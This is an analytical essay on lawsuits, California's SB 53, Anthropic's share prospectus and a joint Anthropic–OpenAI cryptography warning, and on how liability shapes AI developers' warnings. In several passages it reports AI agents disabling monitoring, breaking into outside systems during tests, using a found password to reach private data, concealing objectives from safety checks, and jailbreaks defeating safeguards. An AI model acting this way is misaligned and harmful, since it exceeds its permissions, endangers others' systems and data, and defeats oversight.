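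OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. In its August report, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The report also said the incident had not affected customer data or the company's services.

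The reply about other labs has some legal force, because courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But common practice doesn't settle the question, since a whole industry can be careless. If every major lab had identified the problem, a developer would also find it harder to argue that it was unforeseeable.

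Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance instead of bringing a negligence claim. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof that anyone relied on it. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, and a defendant's knowledge can be decisive. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted the paint for homes while actually knowing of the hazard. A developer's published warnings make it easy to prove what it knew, though Bonta would still have to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered with a public right.

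He wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer a statement reached, as a separate violation. The court order is probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

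Other states had asked for something similar in August. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition called on the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. That would put the burden of proof on OpenAI before any further such test, whereas Bonta has to prove his case in court.

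### Suits over too much warning and too little

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing the most advanced models. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies even more on the defendants' own words. The groups agree with the developers' warnings in general ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a passage about catastrophic harm from Anthropic's filing for its share offering.

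The quotations show that the executives thought AI was dangerous, but they don't identify a precaution that any company left out, and a remark from 2015 is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew about a model it built in 2026. The groups can be less specific than an injured person would have to be, because they object to developing such models at all. But a judge would then have to decide whether that development is unlawful, which many judges would prefer to leave to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the filing that no defendant had responded.

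Florida's lawsuit of June 1, 2026, against OpenAI and Altman makes nearly the opposite complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it continually improves ChatGPT's training to recognise users in distress and direct them to real-world help.

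The two theories are compatible because they concern different dangers. A company can warn prominently about cyberattacks while saying little about how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Florida's case depends on showing that people inside OpenAI knew more than the public did, so internal warnings would be as useful to Florida as public ones are to California.

No court has yet ruled on the merits of these three suits. Courts also haven't settled whether a developer's general warnings make a specific attack foreseeable, whether training a leading model is an abnormally dangerous activity, or whether a developer must pay when a criminal jailbreaks its model. They haven't settled when a model counts as a product either, a category that traditionally means physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, but that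 was an early ruling about one app. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the state's use of product and nuisance law against ChatGPT unusual.

### SB 53 and false statements about catastrophe

California also has a statute written for these companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of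 certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to impress customers could break it, and so could one that claimed its safeguards stopped nearly all attacks when its own tests found otherwise. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not rule out a danger. That statement would be much harder to challenge, because it is false only if the company could have ruled the danger out.

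Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. California courts usually expect whoever relies on an exemption to prove it applies. Once the state has shown that a statement was misleading, the developer would therefore probably have to produce the tests and reasoning behind it. This gives companies a reason to keep records of why they believed their warnings.

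Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The law firm CMS calls that "hardly a major disincentive" in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* and points out that nothing in the law forbids releasing a model with catastrophic risks. The reporting duties are also narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but loss of control over a model qualifies on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met that condition, though a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can qualify under a separate provision.

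### Do lawsuits teach companies to keep quiet?

If a warning helps plaintiffs, a company's lawyers have a reason to advise against publishing it, and perhaps against running the test that would lead to it. Suppose publishing a finding would raise a developer's expected damages by $5 million, while the law imposes a $1 million fine for not publishing and the developer has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would not publish the finding.

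Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, but he accepts in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that liability alone does not solve public good problems, where everyone benefits from an action. A candid warning looks like such a case, since rivals, software makers and governments all benefit from it while the company that publishes it bears the legal cost.

Staying silent also carries legal risk. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, so a company that avoids testing can still lose in court, and concealment can lead to punitive damages. If the company in the example also faced $20 million in punitive damages whenever its silence came to light, silence would cost an expected $10.5 million and publishing would be cheaper. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives developers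 a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. This is convincing about looking for risks, but a company can do that without publishing what it finds.

Strict liability would weaken the incentive to keep quiet. If a company must pay for harm however careful it was, proof that it knew of the danger adds little to an ordinary award of damages. Until strict liability is adopted, though, developers have a reason to keep quiet, because their warnings are among the best arguments for treating the activity as abnormally dangerous. Once a court or legislature did treat it that way, the rule would also cover companies that had given no warnings.

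Lawmakers can also protect candour directly. American courts already refuse to admit repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. That rule does not generally cover a company's published analysis of what went wrong. The law goes further in aviation. Reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the investigators' factual findings can. A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis a developer submits to a safety agency while leaving victims free to prove the underlying facts by other means. If the rule protected those facts too, a company could hide a known danger by putting it in a report.

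SB 53 gives limited protection for disclosing dangers. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it gives developers no immunity for what they disclose. Protecting employees is valuable because they have less reason than the company to worry about its legal bills.

Companies can also face lawsuits for acting on their warnings. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this had made subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers did not object to the companies asking for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

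There is little direct evidence that liability has silenced anyone. In October, after Bonta had announced an investigation, OpenAI published its finding about agents disabling monitoring, and he then quoted it against the company. But he also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details of the incidents it knew about. If he is right, legal pressure discouraged the company from sharing details of particular failures more than it discouraged general warnings. Outsiders need those details more than the warnings to prevent the next failure.

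## Anthropic's share offering and the cryptography warning, autumn 2026

A company that offers shares to the American public must describe the main risks in a prospectus, and buyers can sue if it leaves one out. Selling shares therefore gives a developer reasons to disclose danger, even if other lawsuits give it reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, and its shares began trading in November. On December 5, after both companies had told the US government, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI jointly warned about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

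### What the prospectus says

The "risk factors" section of a prospectus lists what could hurt the investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, while it took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI.

The filing's most quoted phrase, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", comes from a more guarded sentence. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO*, 2026). Amodei has been blunter, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include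 human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions the subject briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Other passages are more specific:

- Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons.
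- Its safeguards are "incomplete", and people have already got round them.
- Its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline.
- Abilities may improve faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

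The statement about weapons goes further than the one Anthropic made in May 2025, when it said only that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give such help. The statement about safeguards is less reassuring than the launch announcement for Fable 5, which described them as robust enough for general release, so investors got a plainer account of the failures than customers did. The two statements can still both be true, since Anthropic also said in June that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak.

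The prospectus also describes break-ins that Anthropic's models committed during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) recounts one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real outside system, changed settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

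In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists its position on safety as a business risk that could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It adds that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These risks were hardly speculative after the export order in June. Anthropic's safety warnings have brought it trouble as well as attention, which weakens the theory that they are simply advertising.

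### Why securities law makes some warnings believable

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the prospectus misstated or omitted an important fact. The company is liable even if it was careful and did not mean to deceive them. Anthropic's offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If the shares fell 20% below the offering price after an undisclosed danger became public, buyers could claim up to about $16 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes.

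Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. That probably explains why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A company that denied known failures would risk an expensive lawsuit, so such an admission is more credible than a reassurance in a launch announcement.

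The penalty for exaggeration is much weaker. An investor scared off by an exaggerated prospectus buys no shares and so has no loss to recover. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, however remote, so the length of the section means little. By Axios' count, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, but those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, run to 50,400.

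Anthropic could hardly have left the risk of extinction out of its prospectus, because its chief executive and several employees had discussed it in public and a plaintiff could have quoted them. Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and legal liability. Much of the prospectus does so, though it still uses the word "existential".

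In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, written for the public. He is right about the gap, but it exists because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. It covers an attack that kills thousands of people because the attack would reduce the value of the shares. The SEC also does not vouch for the contents, as the cover page states.

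The prospectus is good evidence that people have got past Anthropic's safeguards and that its models have broken into real systems, but poor evidence that AI is likely to end humanity, because a careful lawyer would have included that warning whether the probability was 10% or 0.1%. It gives critics who think Anthropic exaggerates no reason to change their minds, and critics who think the company is reckless can quote it.

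### Critics who believe the danger

Several of Anthropic's harshest critics that autumn shared its fears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned before the filing and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Some people suspected a stunt timed for the share sale. The State of AI accepts that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic, but finds that this theory doesn't fit the details well. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to say little in public, and a resignation that accuses it of gambling with lives is an unlikely way to attract investors.

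Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument about consistency most carefully in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He says he does not know whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that rivals would build it less safely. But he thinks a company that takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to change the situation that seems to force it to build.

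Soares also accuses Amodei of evasion. In a September interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. Amodei also said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That answer is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10% to 25%, and a listener who hears both cannot tell which to act on.

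Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and gave nine examples of conduct he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists these with Amodei's answers. Four concern speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and Claude's lead role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two concern commitments: the removal of the promise to stop from the scaling policy, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

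The remaining three items concern what Anthropic has said to politicians and the public. It told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that description. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave Congress a draft bill that would override much state law and, in Calvin's reading, make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. If he is right, the bill is the most damaging item for Anthropic's credibility, because Amodei had used the danger of Mythos to argue that the government should have the power to block models.

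On November 18, the day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the centre's own charges: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakened its scaling policy, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

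More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and Fields medalists, but they agree on less than their number suggests. The signers include Soares; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Gary Marcus, who had accused Anthropic in April of manipulating the media with Mythos; and Connor Leahy, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student. The statement can be read as accusing Anthropic of recklessness if its warnings are true, or of false advertising if they are inflated. The signatures therefore show that many informed people distrust the company, but not which of its claims they disbelieve.

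### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered Calvin at length. He welcomed the scrutiny and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. But he thought much of the list followed from a strategy Anthropic had held openly for years, which he calls a "race to the top".

The argument for the strategy is that a leading developer can influence how its rivals handle safety. When a company outside the race recommends expensive safeguards, developers can reply that nobody could use them and still compete. They can no longer say this once a company with one of the best models uses those safeguards and still wins customers. Regulators can then require safeguards they have seen work, and customers and employees can ask other developers to adopt them. Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that this pressure is "hugely more effective" when it comes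 from a company at the frontier. On this view, the safeguards have influence because of the chips, the computing deals and the faster research, and a developer that gave these up would leave the lead to someone less careful.

He said the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated Anthropic's call for the industry to pace its progress. He also said the looser commitments gave the company flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them.

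Finally, he offered his own list, which he believed far outweighed Calvin's. Within a year Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had restricted help with biology after seeing worrying trial results and blocking possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. It had delayed general access to Mythos-class models, refused the Pentagon's terms, backed export controls, declined to sell to companies based in China, and pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

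Some evidence fits the strategy. OpenAI put biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent two months after Anthropic did so for Opus 4. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). But OpenAI had its own safety framework and was under government pressure, so it might have done both anyway. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the severe critic CA23, lists better safety practices at rival companies among Anthropic's probable achievements, along with the political influence that commercial success brings.

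The same critic expects Anthropic's lead to give it less than a month when it most needs time for safety research. Other developers also influence Anthropic, which cited their behaviour when it loosened its own promise in February. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus says Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Staying at the frontier can justify almost any acceleration unless the company also says what would make it stop.

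### Which costs an outsider can check

Amodei is offering these sacrifices as costly signals. Outsiders can confirm that most of them happened but can seldom measure how large each sacrifice was.

| Sacrifice | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying general access to Mythos-class models | The two months between restricted and general sale | Lost revenue, and whether Anthropic had the computing capacity to serve more customers |
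| Blocking most biology requests | Any customer can test the block | How many customers it drove away |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Court rulings and the president's order to federal agencies | Whether Anthropic expected the punishment |
| Supporting SB 53 | Its public support for the bill | What its lobbyists asked for in private |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Its published terms of service | What those companies would have spent |

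The Pentagon dispute is the easiest of Anthropic's losses to verify because an opponent imposed it in public. But it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence of whether Fable 5 is dangerous if a criminal uses it. The biology block is better evidence because it restricts the product Anthropic warned about.

Amodei has stressed the delay most, but the accounts do not show how much it cost. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. A company growing that fast could have lost billions to the delay or almost nothing, and its totals would look much the same. Mowshowitz lists one safeguard, the retention of customers' data for Fable 5, among the reasons growth had slowed, and notes that the prospectus discusses it. This gives outsiders a little more evidence than the company's word that the safeguard is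 expensive.

Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A sacrifice that a company could not avoid is weaker evidence of what it believes.

Mills raises the worry that shareholders will now push Anthropic to put growth ahead of safety. According to the prospectus, a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. This lets the founders resist shareholder pressure, but it gives no reassurance to someone who doubts their judgement.

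### The cryptography statement of December 5

The cryptography warning came first from the government. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They may be compatible, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a workable attack. A weakness that is harmless to shoppers this year can therefore endanger information that must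 stay secret for decades.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before officials, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated a response. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

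The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They also brought forward their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use, so publishing them did little harm. Outsiders could also check the HAWK result easily. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that researchers can share the code for a complete attack like this and let anyone confirm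 that it recovers keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster, and experts had to make sure that any formal proof stated the right claim.

In December only a small circle of people could do either. When a discovery is more dangerous, there is more reason to hide the evidence for it, so the public has to rely more on someone else's word.

### What outside confirmation adds

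The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

Independent checking would help even with the invented developer whose warnings are true only 180 times out of 660, or about 27%. Suppose an agency with no product to sell checks them and confirms 95% of the true ones and, by mistake, 5% of the false ones. It would confirm 171 true warnings and 24 false ones. A confirmed warning would then have an 88% chance of being right, so the developer's motives would matter much less, even though they had not changed.

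Agreement between rivals also makes the warning more credible, though less than it seems to. Anthropic and OpenAI would each gain by exposing the other's mistake, but both profit when people believe that AI can do remarkable things, and they issued a single text after talking to the same officials. The American agencies have no model to sell, but they helped decide what the companies would disclose. Britain had less influence on the wording, though it relied at least partly on information from the American government.

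Confirming the mathematics also does not establish how much of the work the models did, or how soon a hostile group could repeat it. The companies could offer more evidence without revealing the method. An independent cryptographer could create new keys, using small ones if the attack is still too slow for full-sized keys, and ask the companies to break them. A correct answer would prove that the method works, though the companies would have to tell the cryptographer which algorithm the attack targets.

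The companies' earlier deadline for changing their own systems is also a useful signal, because meeting it costs money and outsiders can check part of the change. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption the server agrees to use. By the middle of 2027, people will be able to tell whether the companies' public services have switched encryption, but not whether their internal systems have.

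Unlike the warning about Mythos, this one did not come with a product. The companies asked people to adopt public standards that anyone may use. The warning still advertised what their unreleased models can do, and both companies said they were strengthening the safeguards on the models they sell to stop customers from developing similar attacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, read the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. A company interested only in attention would probably have written something more alarming.

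The Rupture Brief observes that, because of the secrecy, knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. Someone who distrusts all of them has no way to check how serious the problem is.

### Whether people believe the warnings

Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares after it had warned them about catastrophe, but they may still have believed the warning. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if AI posed no danger, and a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI ends civilisation. The buyer would still pay about $90, because there is a 90% chance that the share keeps its value, and if civilisation ended, money kept in a bank would be worthless too. Refusing to buy would not have made the buyer any safer. Nor could anyone detect a discount of that size in the price of a company whose future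 profits nobody can estimate to within 10%.

Prices are more informative when a warning threatens a particular asset. Bitcoin's security depends on cryptography. On December 5 its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders evidently noticed the joint statement, but the price cannot show whether they trusted the companies or the agencies behind them.

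General questions about trust in AI companies do not measure belief in their warnings either. A person may distrust a tobacco company and still believe its admission that smoking kills, because it goes against the company's interest. Someone else may trust Anthropic to protect their data but find its talk of extinction absurd. A useful survey would focus on a particular warning and include separate questions about whether the danger is real and whether the safeguards work.

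To isolate the effect of selling, researchers could give all readers the same warning about a model and randomly vary whether they are told that the developer sells it and whether they are told that a government agency has confirmed the danger. If readers believed the warning less when the model was on sale, the difference would measure how much the sale reduced the warning's credibility. If the agency's confirmation removed that difference, developers would have a strong reason to seek outside tests before issuing a warning.
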